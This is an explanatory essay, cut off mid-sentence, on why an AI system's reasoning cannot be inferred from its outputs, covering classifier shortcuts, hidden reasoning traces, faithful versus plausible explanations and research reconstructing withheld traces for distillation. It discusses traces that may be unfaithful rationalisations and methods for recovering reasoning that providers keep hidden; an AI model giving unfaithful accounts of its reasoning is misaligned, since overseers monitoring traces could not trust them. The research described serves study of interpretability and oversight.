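# Why an AI system's reasoning cannot be read off its final output, compared with the opacity of expert judgement

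## Results, processes and explanations

A diagnosis, a court ruling, a proof and a refused loan are all results that a person or a computer system delivers at the end of some work. The process is the chain of causes, in a brain or a machine, that produced the result. The result alone often shows little of the process. People have long put up with this in doctors, judges and other experts, and they now face it in artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. Whether the two situations are alike is disputed, partly because words like "reason" and "explain" have several meanings.

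Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's back and sends the picture to a dermatologist and to an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Both return the result "malignant". The results agree, but the dermatologist and the classifier are both black boxes to the family doctor, who can see what goes in and what comes out but not the process in between. Perhaps the dermatologist noticed an uneven border, or perhaps the patient's age in the covering letter influenced the diagnosis. The classifier may have responded to the pigment of the mole, or to a ring of surgical ink that a nurse had drawn around it. The result is consistent with all of these processes, a situation that philosophers call underdetermination.

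### From a picture to a word

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a typical classifier for skin lesions, built on a standard design called VGG16. The program first resizes each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels. Three numbers describe the colour of each pixel, so the picture enters the network as a list of about 150,000 numbers.

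The list then passes through a series of layers. A layer consists of many small units, and each unit does much the same sum. It multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the unit gives

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the number a is the unit's activation. In VGG16, thirteen layers of this kind scan the picture for local patterns, with further layers in between that condense what they find, and three more layers combine everything. The last layer has only two units. The program turns their totals into two probabilities, one for malignant and one for benign, which add up to 1. The word that the family doctor reads is a label for the larger one.

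A program sets the network's weights automatically during training. It runs labelled pictures through the network and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the answers less wrong. Nauta and colleagues used 80% of about 21,800 labelled images for this, and adjusted only the final layers of a network that already had general training on pictures. Developers therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). A unit may come to respond to uneven borders, but nothing in the design labels it that way, and a person who reads the weights sees only numbers.

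### Models that write before they answer

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, do the same sort of arithmetic on text. The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. The network then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

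A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out some working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If the family doctor had sent the photograph to such a model, it might have written several paragraphs about border, colour and size before answering "malignant". The software developer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026 that traces are ordinary text, which special markers separate from the final answer so that the software can send the two to different places.

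Traces can be much longer than answers. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's documentation from the GPT-5.5 period, a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response. In a sample response on the same page, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, and the user would have seen the other 162.

The large American providers withhold the raw trace. OpenAI offers a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes a similar arrangement in which users get only the final output unless they switch summaries on. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature in Claude models, explains that recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field in place of the trace by default. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but no setting returns the original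 text. Users who read "the model's reasoning" in these products are therefore reading another system's account of it.

OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor traces for signs of, for example, manipulation. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the model to keep its traces presentable, and the company did not want to show users traces without such training. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts traces to protect against distillation, in which competitors could collect traces in bulk and train their own models on them.

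### Computation, trace and history

A provider that published every trace in full would reveal only part of the process. The network runs in full to produce each token in a trace, and the trace does not record the activations from those runs. The trace does affect the answer, because the network takes it as input when computing the answer, but it does not record that computation either.

The dermatologist's case is roughly parallel. Her brain activity corresponds to the computation, and anything she muttered or wrote down while looking at the picture would correspond to the trace. A person can think without muttering, and a network can also compute a good deal that never appears in its trace.

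The final output may also not show the history of the work: who steered it, what sources were available and how many attempts came before. Suppose the dermatologist had telephoned a colleague, or had read in the covering letter that the patient's mother died of melanoma. Or suppose a technician had run the classifier on five photographs of the mole, got "benign" four times and forwarded only the fifth result. None of this is inside the dermatologist's head or the network alone, and even a perfect record of the final computation would miss the four discarded runs. The history is often the easiest of these things to document, because an email log or a record of every query would be enough, without any theory of brains or networks. It is also easy to leave out, though credit for a result can depend on it. A report that an AI system wrote after one short instruction may be word for word identical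 to one it wrote after fifty corrections from a specialist.

### Why a process is opaque

Sometimes a process is opaque because somebody is withholding it. A loan officer may work through a printed checklist and refuse to show it to applicants, and the bank may later replace her with a scoring program that it also keeps secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call this deliberate opacity. Decision-makers usually defend it by saying that the method is a trade secret, or that people who knew it would use it to obtain favourable decisions they do not merit. Cofone and Strandburg accept that either worry can be genuine, but argue that regulators should not take it at face value, because the same secrecy can cover bias or careless design. The hidden reasoning traces are also deliberately opaque, since the text exists in readable form and the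 provider has decided not to release it.

Other processes are open to inspection but too complex to follow. A public inquiry can publish every hearing and memorandum, and readers may still be unable to tell which of ten thousand pages persuaded the panel. Neural networks are an extreme case. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it, record every activation, and change an activation to see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues note that no biological brain is this accessible to researchers. They still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and they warn that it may widen as models grow. The difficulty is turning millions of visible numbers into an explanation that a person can use.

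In other cases, experts do not know the process behind their own judgements. Our dermatologist may see at a glance that a mole is wrong but be unable to say what she saw, much as people recognise a friend's face without being able to describe how. This is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Similarly, a developer may not know how a program reaches its output. In the archive that Nauta and colleagues used, 46% of the benign images (8,973) contained coloured patches used to calibrate colour, and none of the malignant images did. To test whether the classifier had learned this difference, the team painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images and inserted patches into 361 malignant ones. The classifier's benign diagnoses relied partly on the patches, and inserting them into malignant images significantly increased the number of misdiagnoses. A developer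 who had checked only the accuracy score would not have known that the classifier was using the patches.

These causes often occur together. A hospital that buys a commercial classifier may find that the vendor will not release the weights, that nobody could follow them if it did, and that the vendor cannot state the rule they implement. But the causes need different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, but it cannot make a network simple or help a dermatologist put her judgement into words. Cofone and Strandburg think that people overstate the technical obstacle, since a company can disclose a great deal about even an inscrutable system, including the characteristics of its training data and its pattern of errors. For example, a description of the archive that counted the patches by diagnosis would have pointed a careful reader towards the explanation without revealing any weights.

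### What caused a result and what justifies it

A judge hears a dispute over a deposit. Within ten minutes she dislikes the landlord and is sure that the tenant should win. That evening she writes an opinion explaining that the lease required an itemised list of damage within thirty days, that the landlord never sent one, and that higher courts have ordered repayment in the same situation. Every step in the opinion is correct, and an appeal court would uphold the ruling.

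Her opinion is a justification: it gives grounds that show the verdict to be correct, whatever caused it. A causal explanation would identify what produced the verdict, in this case her dislike of the landlord. A rough test for telling the two apart is whether she would still have ruled for the tenant, on some other ground, if the landlord had sent the list on time. If so, the missing list did not produce her verdict, however well it supports it. The test is only rough because a verdict can have two causes, each of them sufficient. Everyday language blurs the difference, since "The tenant won because the landlord sent no list" can be a remark about the law or about the judge.

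Whether someone needs to know that a result is right or what caused it depends on their purpose. An appeal court asks whether a ruling is lawful and can ignore the judge's feelings. A landlord who suspects that the judge always sides with tenants is asking a causal question, which the soundness of the opinion does not answer. Similarly, when a classifier labels a mole "malignant", a biopsy can show that the label is right even if the classifier responded only to ink on the skin. A hospital that plans to use the classifier in a clinic where nobody marks patients' skin needs to know about the ink. Nauta and colleagues answered a causal question of this kind by changing one thing in the pictures and measuring how the output changed.

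### Faithful and plausible reasons

Most people who want to know about a process ask for an explanation in words. A stated reason is the reason a person or system gives for a result, either at the time or afterwards. A stated reason or reasoning trace is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the result. A stated reason is plausible if it sounds convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

If the dermatologist and a program both give "uneven border and mixed colours" as their reason, any doctor would find it plausible, but it is faithful only if the border and colours led to the diagnosis. The program's actual reason could be "there was ink around it", even though that sounds absurd as a ground for diagnosing cancer. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which surgical skin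 markings raised the melanoma scores of a certified network. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. A dermatologist's faithful reason might likewise be that she missed a melanoma last week and has been jumpy since. Because such reasons are unflattering, they are less likely to be offered and more useful to have.

An explanation can also be only partly faithful. Rahman and colleagues describe another study, which found that five dermatology classifiers used the pigmentation of the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Explaining those classifiers' results by "irregular pigmentation" alone would have been true but misleadingly incomplete.

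A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful takes other evidence, ideally a case in which the real cause is known beforehand. Rahman and colleagues created such cases by training 16 classifiers, each to detect one chosen feature of a lesion, and checking whether explanation methods could identify that feature. An established method that works from the network's activations succeeded on 11 of the 16. The team's own method, which alters the picture one feature at a time, succeeded on all 16, but it also gave statistically significant responses for classifiers trained on shuffled labels, where there was no real feature to identify. In 2024, OpenAI made faithfulness an explicit condition for interpreting reasoning traces, writing that reading a hidden trace would reveal the model's thought process "assuming it is faithful and legible".

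## Why one result fits many processes

A hallway lamp has a switch at each end, A and B, and it lights up when exactly one of the switches is up. A control chip could produce this behaviour by working out whether at least one switch is up, then whether both are, and lighting the lamp if the first is true and the second false:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

A different chip could check separately for the two situations in which the lamp should shine:

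(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two switches have only four settings, so anyone can test the lamp in all of them in a few seconds. In the table, 1 means true (or "lamp on") and 0 means false.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Lamp, first chip | A and not B | B and not A | Lamp, second chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
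| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lamp columns agree in every row, but the steps in between differ. Halfway through, the first chip holds the values (1, 0) whenever exactly one switch is up, so those values do not show which one it is. The second chip's values identify the switch, but they are (0, 0) whether both switches are up or both are down. A person who sees only the lamp cannot discover any of this, and more testing will not help, because all four settings have already been tested. A third chip might do no logic and just store the four rows.

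Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the formulas for "exactly one of A and B" that use only "and", "or" and "not", nested at most three deep. There are 56. (They also found many rival explanations inside small neural networks trained on the same rule.)

Different processes can therefore produce the same result. Anyone who knows the chip can calculate what the lamp will do, but nobody can work out the chip from the lamp without a further assumption, such as that the manufacturer sells only one design. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together fix its parameters uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues extend the word to explanations. Dawson (2022) explains a related distinction from psychology in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the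 same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations, so the two chips are only weakly equivalent.

### How much an answer can reveal

Information theory puts a number on the problem. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and n bits is the uncertainty of a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely options. Let X be a question put to a language model, Z its hidden reasoning trace and Y its answer. Someone who knows only the question has an uncertainty of H(Z|X) about the trace. Once they also know the answer, the uncertainty that remains is, on average,

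H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|X) − I(Z;Y|X)

where the last term is the information that the trace and the answer share, given the question. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses the same quantity in the other direction, to measure how far a trace narrows down the correct answer. An answer cannot share more information than it contains, so the shared term is at most H(Y|X), and

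H(Z|X,Y) ≥ H(Z|X) − H(Y|X)

Suppose that a reasoning trace is 1,000 tokens long and that each token, given those before it, adds 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. The total uncertainty about the trace is then 500 bits. A yes/no answer provides at most one bit of information, so at least 499 bits of uncertainty remain. If all possible traces were equally likely, 500 bits would correspond to a 151-digit number of traces. Learning one bit would halve that number, which would still have 151 digits.

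The figure of 0.5 bits per token is an assumption, but a reasonable one. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of a million tokens from reasoning traces and found that four in five lay below 0.672, which is about one bit if the scale uses natural logarithms, as is common. Many tokens are almost certain given the text before them. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. But halving the figure to 0.25 bits per token would still leave at least 249 bits unknown.

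The bound holds on average over the possible answers, but a particular answer can reveal far more. For example, a model might answer "yes" only after writing one stock sentence, and "no" after any of a billion different traces. A "yes" then identifies the trace. If "yes" is rare, though, most readers will get a "no" and learn almost nothing about the trace.

A more serious limitation is that these bits count wording as well as method. Choosing between "so" and "therefore", for example, adds to the entropy of the trace without changing the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" are both likely, so the entropy is high even though the choice makes no substantive difference. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that tokens used to plan a solution made up less than 10% of the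 high-entropy tokens. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) accordingly divides the entropy of a trace between scaffolding, such as connectives and formatting, and content.

With 499 bits missing, nobody can therefore reconstruct the text of a trace from a yes/no answer, but it may still be possible to work out the method. If a model is equally likely to have used either of two methods, the reader lacks only one bit about which it was, and a yes/no answer supplies that bit if one method always leads to "yes" and the other to "no". How much an answer reveals about the method depends on how much the candidate methods differ in the answers they would produce to that question.

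### Choosing the next photograph

The family doctor with the photograph of a mole can make this precise with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. The doctor multiplies the existing odds by the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

If the photograph shows a ruler next to the mole, the classifier may be relying on the lesion or on the ruler. It could have learned to rely on the ruler from an archive in which dermatologists mostly measured the moles that worried them. In an invented example, a classifier that relies on the lesion would label this picture "malignant" with probability 0.9, and one that relies on the ruler would do so with probability 0.8. If the doctor initially considers the two equally likely, a "malignant" label changes the odds to 0.9 to 0.8, which raises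 the probability that the classifier relies on the lesion from 50% to about 53%. The doctor has learned almost nothing about the process, even if the diagnosis is correct.

The doctor then submits a second photograph, of a lesion that a biopsy has shown to be malignant, with no ruler in the picture. A lesion-reading process would again answer "malignant" with probability 0.9, but a ruler-reading process would do so with probability 0.1. If the classifier returns "malignant", the odds of lesion-reading to ruler-reading rise to (0.9 × 0.9) to (0.8 × 0.1), or about ten to one, and the probability of lesion-reading is 91%. The two photographs would both have produced the same one-word result, but starting from even odds, the first could be expected to yield 0.014 bits of information about the process and the second 0.53 bits.

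The doctor could instead have sent more pictures of malignant moles with rulers. Each answer of "malignant" would multiply the odds in favour of lesion-reading by only 9/8, and each answer of "benign" would halve them. If the classifier did read lesions, it would typically take about sixty such pictures to reach the 91% that one well-chosen picture gave. If both processes were equally likely to answer "malignant" whenever a ruler was present, no number of pictures with rulers would distinguish them.

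The 91% also depends on the doctor's list of hypotheses. Suppose a third process reads the texture of the surrounding skin and would also have answered "malignant" with probability 0.9 on both occasions. If all three processes were equally likely at the start, lesion-reading ends up at 48%, level with skin-reading. Real classifiers can also mix such cues, like the dermatology programs that Rahman and colleagues describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term underspecification for this kind of underdetermination. It proposes restricting the explanations under consideration, for instance to the simplest. That can work, but the restriction is an extra assumption that does not come from the results.

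A single result rules out the processes that could not have produced it, but it does little to separate the rest unless some of them would probably have given a different answer. With many results, researchers can measure a pattern, such as how often "malignant" occurs with a ruler or an uneven border, and predict the system's behaviour on similar inputs. The pattern cannot separate two features that always occur together, a familiar difficulty for researchers who study courts through their rulings. Testers can separate such features by choosing cases that break the link, as Nauta and colleagues did when they inserted coloured patches into malignant images. But test cases can separate only processes that somebody has thought of and that disagree on some input, so they cannot separate the two lamp chips, which agree on every input.

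### A machine that looks up its answers

Two very different processes can give the same answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores in advance every conversation that could take place. His setting was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. People can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list all the hour-long conversations in which at least one party's replies are sensible.

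The machine only searches this list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge replies, it keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one of those and types its fourth line. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand. He compared it to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once and makes brilliant moves only by copying each one's moves against the other.

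Block accepted that a being could be intelligent without working as humans do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. To show that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, he needed only one process that produces the right behaviour but is clearly not intelligent.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) reports that Copeland and Proudfoot raised it, and that Dowe and Hájek wanted to admit only programs of reasonable size to the test. In McDermott's version, the judge can type up to 500 characters at a time. A 30-character keyboard then allows more than 10⁷⁰⁰ different opening remarks, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

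Block's argument was about what is possible in principle, so the size of the table does not refute it. In a real system, however, memory is limited, so breadth of performance can be evidence about the process. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. If a program that fits on a memory stick consistently multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be calculating the products rather than looking them up, although the results do not show which method it uses. The same inference fails for the lamp, whose full table has four rows, and for an examination whose questions circulated beforehand.

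Response times also provide evidence. McDermott imagines asking the machine, which imitates someone's aunt, for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. A person would need longer for the division, so a judge would soon detect a machine that typed at a fixed speed. McDermott therefore stores a time with every character in the table. This makes the table even larger, but judges can no longer detect the machine by timing its replies. The hour limit matters too, because the machine has no replies after the last stored line. Judges who compared notes might also notice that all their conversations came from the same table.

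McDermott himself objects to the toaster comparison. A programmer might one day produce such a table without anyone composing the replies, by using software to convert a computer model of a human mind into a faster version that looks everything up. If the original model deserved to be called intelligent, he argues, the table might too. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. These disputes are about what intelligence is. Even if McDermott is right, the model and the table arrive at each reply by different steps, and a transcript would not show which had produced it.

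### Pictures, propositions and response times

Block's machine has to store its delays separately. The psychologist John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that two quite different processes could have the same delays at each step. Psychologists were then debating what happens when people picture something. One camp held that the mind uses a representation much like a picture, and the other that it uses propositions, which are abstract statements such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle".

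Anderson treated a theory of this kind as three operations. An encoding E turns a stimulus s into an internal representation, a transformation T changes the representation, and a decoding D turns it into a response, so that the response is D(T(E(s))). Suppose that every picture in the first theory corresponds to exactly one set of propositions in the second, with a computable translation f from pictures to propositions and f⁻¹ back again. The second theory can then use the operations

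E* = f∘E, T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, D* = D∘f⁻¹

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. When these run in sequence, every f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, and the response is again D(T(E(s))). The theories agree on every stimulus. Since each step in one has a matching step in the other, they also agree on response times, provided that matching steps take equally long. This proviso is not free. As written, T* includes two translations on top of T, so Anderson had to assume that the propositional system runs fast enough to fit them in. He thought that too little was known about the brain in 1978 to exclude this.

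Anderson used a well-known experiment to show that the imitation need not always translate back and forth, which makes the proof more interesting. Participants see a tilted letter and decide whether it is a normal R or a mirror image. On the picture theory, they rotate a grid of dark and light squares in small steps until the letter is upright. On the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of lines and angles and changes the number for the letter's orientation, also in small steps. Anderson thought that assuming slow changes in a number was no more arbitrary than assuming slow turns of a picture.

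He concluded that, without decisive physiological data, nobody could establish whether mental images are pictorial or propositional. Behavioural experiments could still rule out models, because most models make different predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents. No model of the time accounted for all the known results on imagery, so there was plenty to test. He suggested using physiology, parsimony and efficiency to choose between equivalent models.

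Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support the conclusion. The fallacies he listed included assuming that a reversible translation links the states of rival theories, and thinking that a propositional model deserves equal credence once someone has made it fit data that favoured images. Anderson's assumption about speed also looks vulnerable. If researchers knew independently how long the basic operations take, as they often do for a computer, they could rule out imitations that need too many operations.

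In a task from the 1960s, people memorised a short list of items and then judged whether a test item was on it. Their response times rose in a straight line with the length of the list, and many psychologists inferred that the mind checks items serially, one after another. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, pointed out that this does not follow, because a parallel process that checks all the items at once, but slows down as the list grows, can produce the same line.

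He then described experiments that can separate them. For example, a task might have two parts that take 300 milliseconds each, and two ways of making it harder, each of which slows a different part by 100 milliseconds. If the parts run serially, the total is 600 milliseconds, and it rises to 700 with one difficulty and 800 with both. If they run in parallel and both must finish, the total is 300, then 400 with one difficulty, and still 400 with both, because the delays overlap. Real response times vary from trial to trial, but the averages still show the difference. The method assumes that each difficulty affects only its own part, and Townsend warned that every such method needs assumptions of this kind. Two decades later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly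 hard to tell apart", while reviewing methods that had succeeded.

Mistakes can be as informative as delays. Dawson describes an experiment on briefly seen letters in which people mistook an E for an F more often than an F for an E. We would expect this if the mind recognises letters by collecting their strokes and sometimes misses one, since an E without its bottom line is an F. Comparing whole shapes would not obviously produce more errors in one direction. Correct answers alone would not have revealed this difference, because any process that works well gives the same ones.

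Buller argues in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that we cannot use response times and verbal reports to choose between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. This requirement seems too strict for coarse questions, such as whether a system looks up its answers or calculates them, but it may be right for a distinction as fine as Anderson's.

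### Results that reveal a lot

A pupil is asked for 52 − 38 and writes 26. An experienced teacher will suspect at once that the pupil subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 3 from 5 and 2 from 8, regardless of which was on top. The teacher can guess the method from this one answer because they already know the handful of mistakes that children commonly make, and few of those lead to 26. The correct answer, 14, would have been consistent with every sound method of subtraction, and with copying from another pupil.

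Someone may already know so much about how a result is produced that seeing the result adds little. An engineer who has the circuit diagram of a pocket calculator knows how it gets 56 from 7 × 8 before she presses the keys. In the lesion example, a doctor who was already 99% sure that the classifier reads lesions would be 99.1% sure after the first photograph. Nearly all of her confidence would come from earlier evidence, such as previous tests or an inspection of the training images.

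Longer results can reveal more about the process that produced them. At the assumed rate of half a bit per token, a 200-token answer holds 100 bits, so it can remove at most 100 bits of uncertainty about the trace instead of one. A longer answer can also contain more odd details that only a few processes would produce. For example, if a report repeats an unusual misprint from an earlier document, its writer almost certainly had access to that document or a copy of it.

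An output that includes the working narrows down the possible processes further. Dawson recounts how Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked out which digits the letters stand for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. From one person's transcript they drew a map of 238 successive states of knowledge, and they then wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80% of it. They could not have built so detailed a model from the finished sum, which is the same for everyone who solves the puzzle. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, following how a model's probabilities for the candidate answers shift as its reasoning trace unfolds.

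Written working shows one way to reach a result, but the result may have been reached another way. A pupil can do a long multiplication on a calculator and fill in the intermediate lines afterwards. If the lines are correct, the page will look the same as if the pupil had done it by hand. A teacher who wants to know how the pupil works can watch them do the next one.

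## Attempts to recover an AI system's hidden reasoning from its answers

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows its full reasoning traces. Researchers can therefore withhold a trace from another model, have that model reconstruct it from the answer, and compare the reconstruction with the original. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov ran this test in March 2026 for their paper *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They wanted to know whether hiding a model's traces prevents competitors from training their own models on its reasoning.

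### From a worked solution to a monologue

The reconstructing model receives a question and R1's final answer, and writes a long trace that could have led from one to the other. The answer is a worked solution. For example, one question asks how many terms remain after expanding (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶ and combining like terms. R1's answer gives the number, 1,014² = 1,028,196, explains that a term cancels unless the exponents of y and z add up to an even number, and shows how to count the remaining terms. A reconstruction that uses this argument may have copied it from the answer. A one-word result like "malignant" would give the model much less information.

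The output reads like a person thinking aloud. For the question about terms, the model also saw a short summary of R1's trace. The real and reconstructed traces reach the same formula but contain different corrections. In the passages the paper prints, R1 rejects the intuition that the exponents of y and z must each be even, while the reconstruction corrects a miscount for the power 3. The wording gives no sign that R1 did not write the reconstruction.

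Most of the scores come from a version without summaries. The untrained model in the table is an ordinary chat model given only instructions. The other two are copies of it trained on 10,000 questions that were not in the test.

| Reconstructing model | Average length in tokens | Word-overlap F1 | Overlap of adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,040 | 37.6 | 16.4 |
| Trained on a weaker model's traces | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.9 |
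| Trained on R1's own traces | 6,021 | 57.1 | 38.9 |

R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens.

### What a score of 57 means

Word-overlap F1 combines two fractions: the share of the reconstruction's words that occur in the original (precision) and the share of the original's words that occur in the reconstruction (recall). Suppose that the real trace is "Factoring looked promising but it failed, so I substituted" and the reconstruction is "Factoring looked promising and it worked". They share four words: "factoring", "looked", "promising" and "it". Precision is 4 out of 6 and recall is 4 out of 9, so

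F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.53

or 53 on a scale of 100. These two sentences contradict each other about what happened, yet they score about as well as the trained models did. (The published scores count tokens instead of words, but the principle is the same.)

Two long texts about the same problem will overlap a good deal even if they were written independently, because both will repeat the symbols in the question and use common words such as "so" and "the". To interpret a score of 57, we would therefore need to know how two independent R1 traces for the same question would score against each other. They would differ because R1 chooses its tokens partly at random. If they scored about 57, the reconstruction would resemble the hidden trace as closely as a fresh run of R1 does. It might capture R1's usual approach to such problems but nothing specific to the hidden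 trace. If they scored 80, the reconstruction would be missing much of even that usual approach.

Zhang and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a score for traces written from the question alone, which would show how much the answer contributed. Part of the improvement over the untrained model must come from length, since a 1,000-token text can include only a limited share of the vocabulary in a text six times as long.

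A summary of the real trace contains information about that trace, so it should help a model reconstruct it. But adding summaries raised the score of the model trained on weaker traces only from 49.0 to 52.8, and lowered the untrained model's score from 37.6 to 35.4. Zhang and colleagues think that overlap measures understate what the summaries add. They may be right, but if a measure barely reflects real information about a trace, a high score on it is also weak evidence that a reconstruction is accurate. Even a word-for-word copy of R1's trace would not show whether the trace itself was faithful.

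### Useful traces and true ones

The reconstructions worked much better as training material. Zhang and colleagues trained two smaller "student" models on them, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and trained other copies on R1's real traces. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the invented reasoning was roughly as effective for training as R1's own. The Qwen student solved 74.1% after training on traces reconstructed without summaries and 72.2% after training on real ones, and the Llama student solved 62.0% and 59.6% respectively. These differences amount to only about ten problems each and could be chance. The real traces did better on some other tests. On JEEBench, a set of exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the Qwen student scored 43.7% with real traces and 33.2% with reconstructions.

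Zhang and colleagues attribute the cases where reconstructions won to the backtracking and dead ends in R1's traces, which a model that already has the answer can leave out. Their example is a proof that x² + y² < 1 for positive numbers with x³ + y³ = x − y. In the printed excerpt, R1 tries a general inequality for convex functions, then the substitution x = y + k, and gets nowhere with either. The reconstruction sets t = y/x, which gives

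x² + y² = (1 − t)(1 + t²) / (1 + t³)

This is less than 1 if t(2t² − t + 1) is positive, which it is for every positive t. A student would learn more from the reconstruction, but only because it leaves out what R1 wrote. A textbook proof may likewise teach better than the mathematician's crossed-out notes, but nobody would use it to find out what the notes contained.

A reconstructed trace's usefulness for training is not evidence that it matches the original reasoning. Zhang and colleagues want traces that are consistent with the question and answer and that improve a student model, but they do not require the traces to match the originals. They also applied the method to GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model whose traces are hidden, so they could not compare the reconstructions with the originals. The Qwen student still scored 41.6% on JEEBench after training on the reconstructions, against 27.6%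 after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone.

*RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that writes reasoning to accompany the answers of closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Wang, Xu and colleagues call these traces "auditable", meaning that they are orderly and self-contained and do not give away the answer early. But they warn that such a trace can still be a rationalisation after the fact, and they neither require nor claim that it recovers the model's true reasoning. In their view, the answer rules out derivations that reach a different answer, but a terse answer leaves more for the writing model to fill in from its own habits. Their controlled test covered a single mathematics problem, so it shows only that the software runs.

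In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026), Shen, Fu and colleagues use a model to reconstruct reasoning from a final answer. The model must use the answer "privately" and write as if it were seeing the problem for the first time, so its monologue describes a discovery that never took place. Student models trained on these monologues beat those trained on real reasoning traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science questions. The researchers say that a student's accuracy does not establish that anyone has recovered the original reasoning.

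Shen and colleagues tested resemblance separately, with a control that the R1 experiment lacked. Five families of models answered the same mathematics problems, and the system reconstructed a trace from each answer. A language model acting as judge then saw one family's real trace beside two reconstructions, one from that family's answer and one from another family's answer with the same final result. If answers contained no information about their traces beyond that result, the judge should have preferred the reconstruction from the same family's answer about half the time. It did so in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the family, and a second judge did so in 55% to 58%.

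So a worked answer carries some information about the trace behind it, even for a family that the system had not seen in training. It is less clear what kind of information this is. The judges considered phrasing and notation as well as the method of solution, and a model that tends to use a certain notation will probably use it in both its trace and its answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not identify which cues were responsible.

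### How a visible answer changes the reasoning

Reasoning written with the answer in view differs from reasoning written without it, and the difference is measurable. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, compared a model's uncertainty about each next token of a trace in the two situations. For a question Q, an answer A and the trace R₍<t₎ written so far, they averaged

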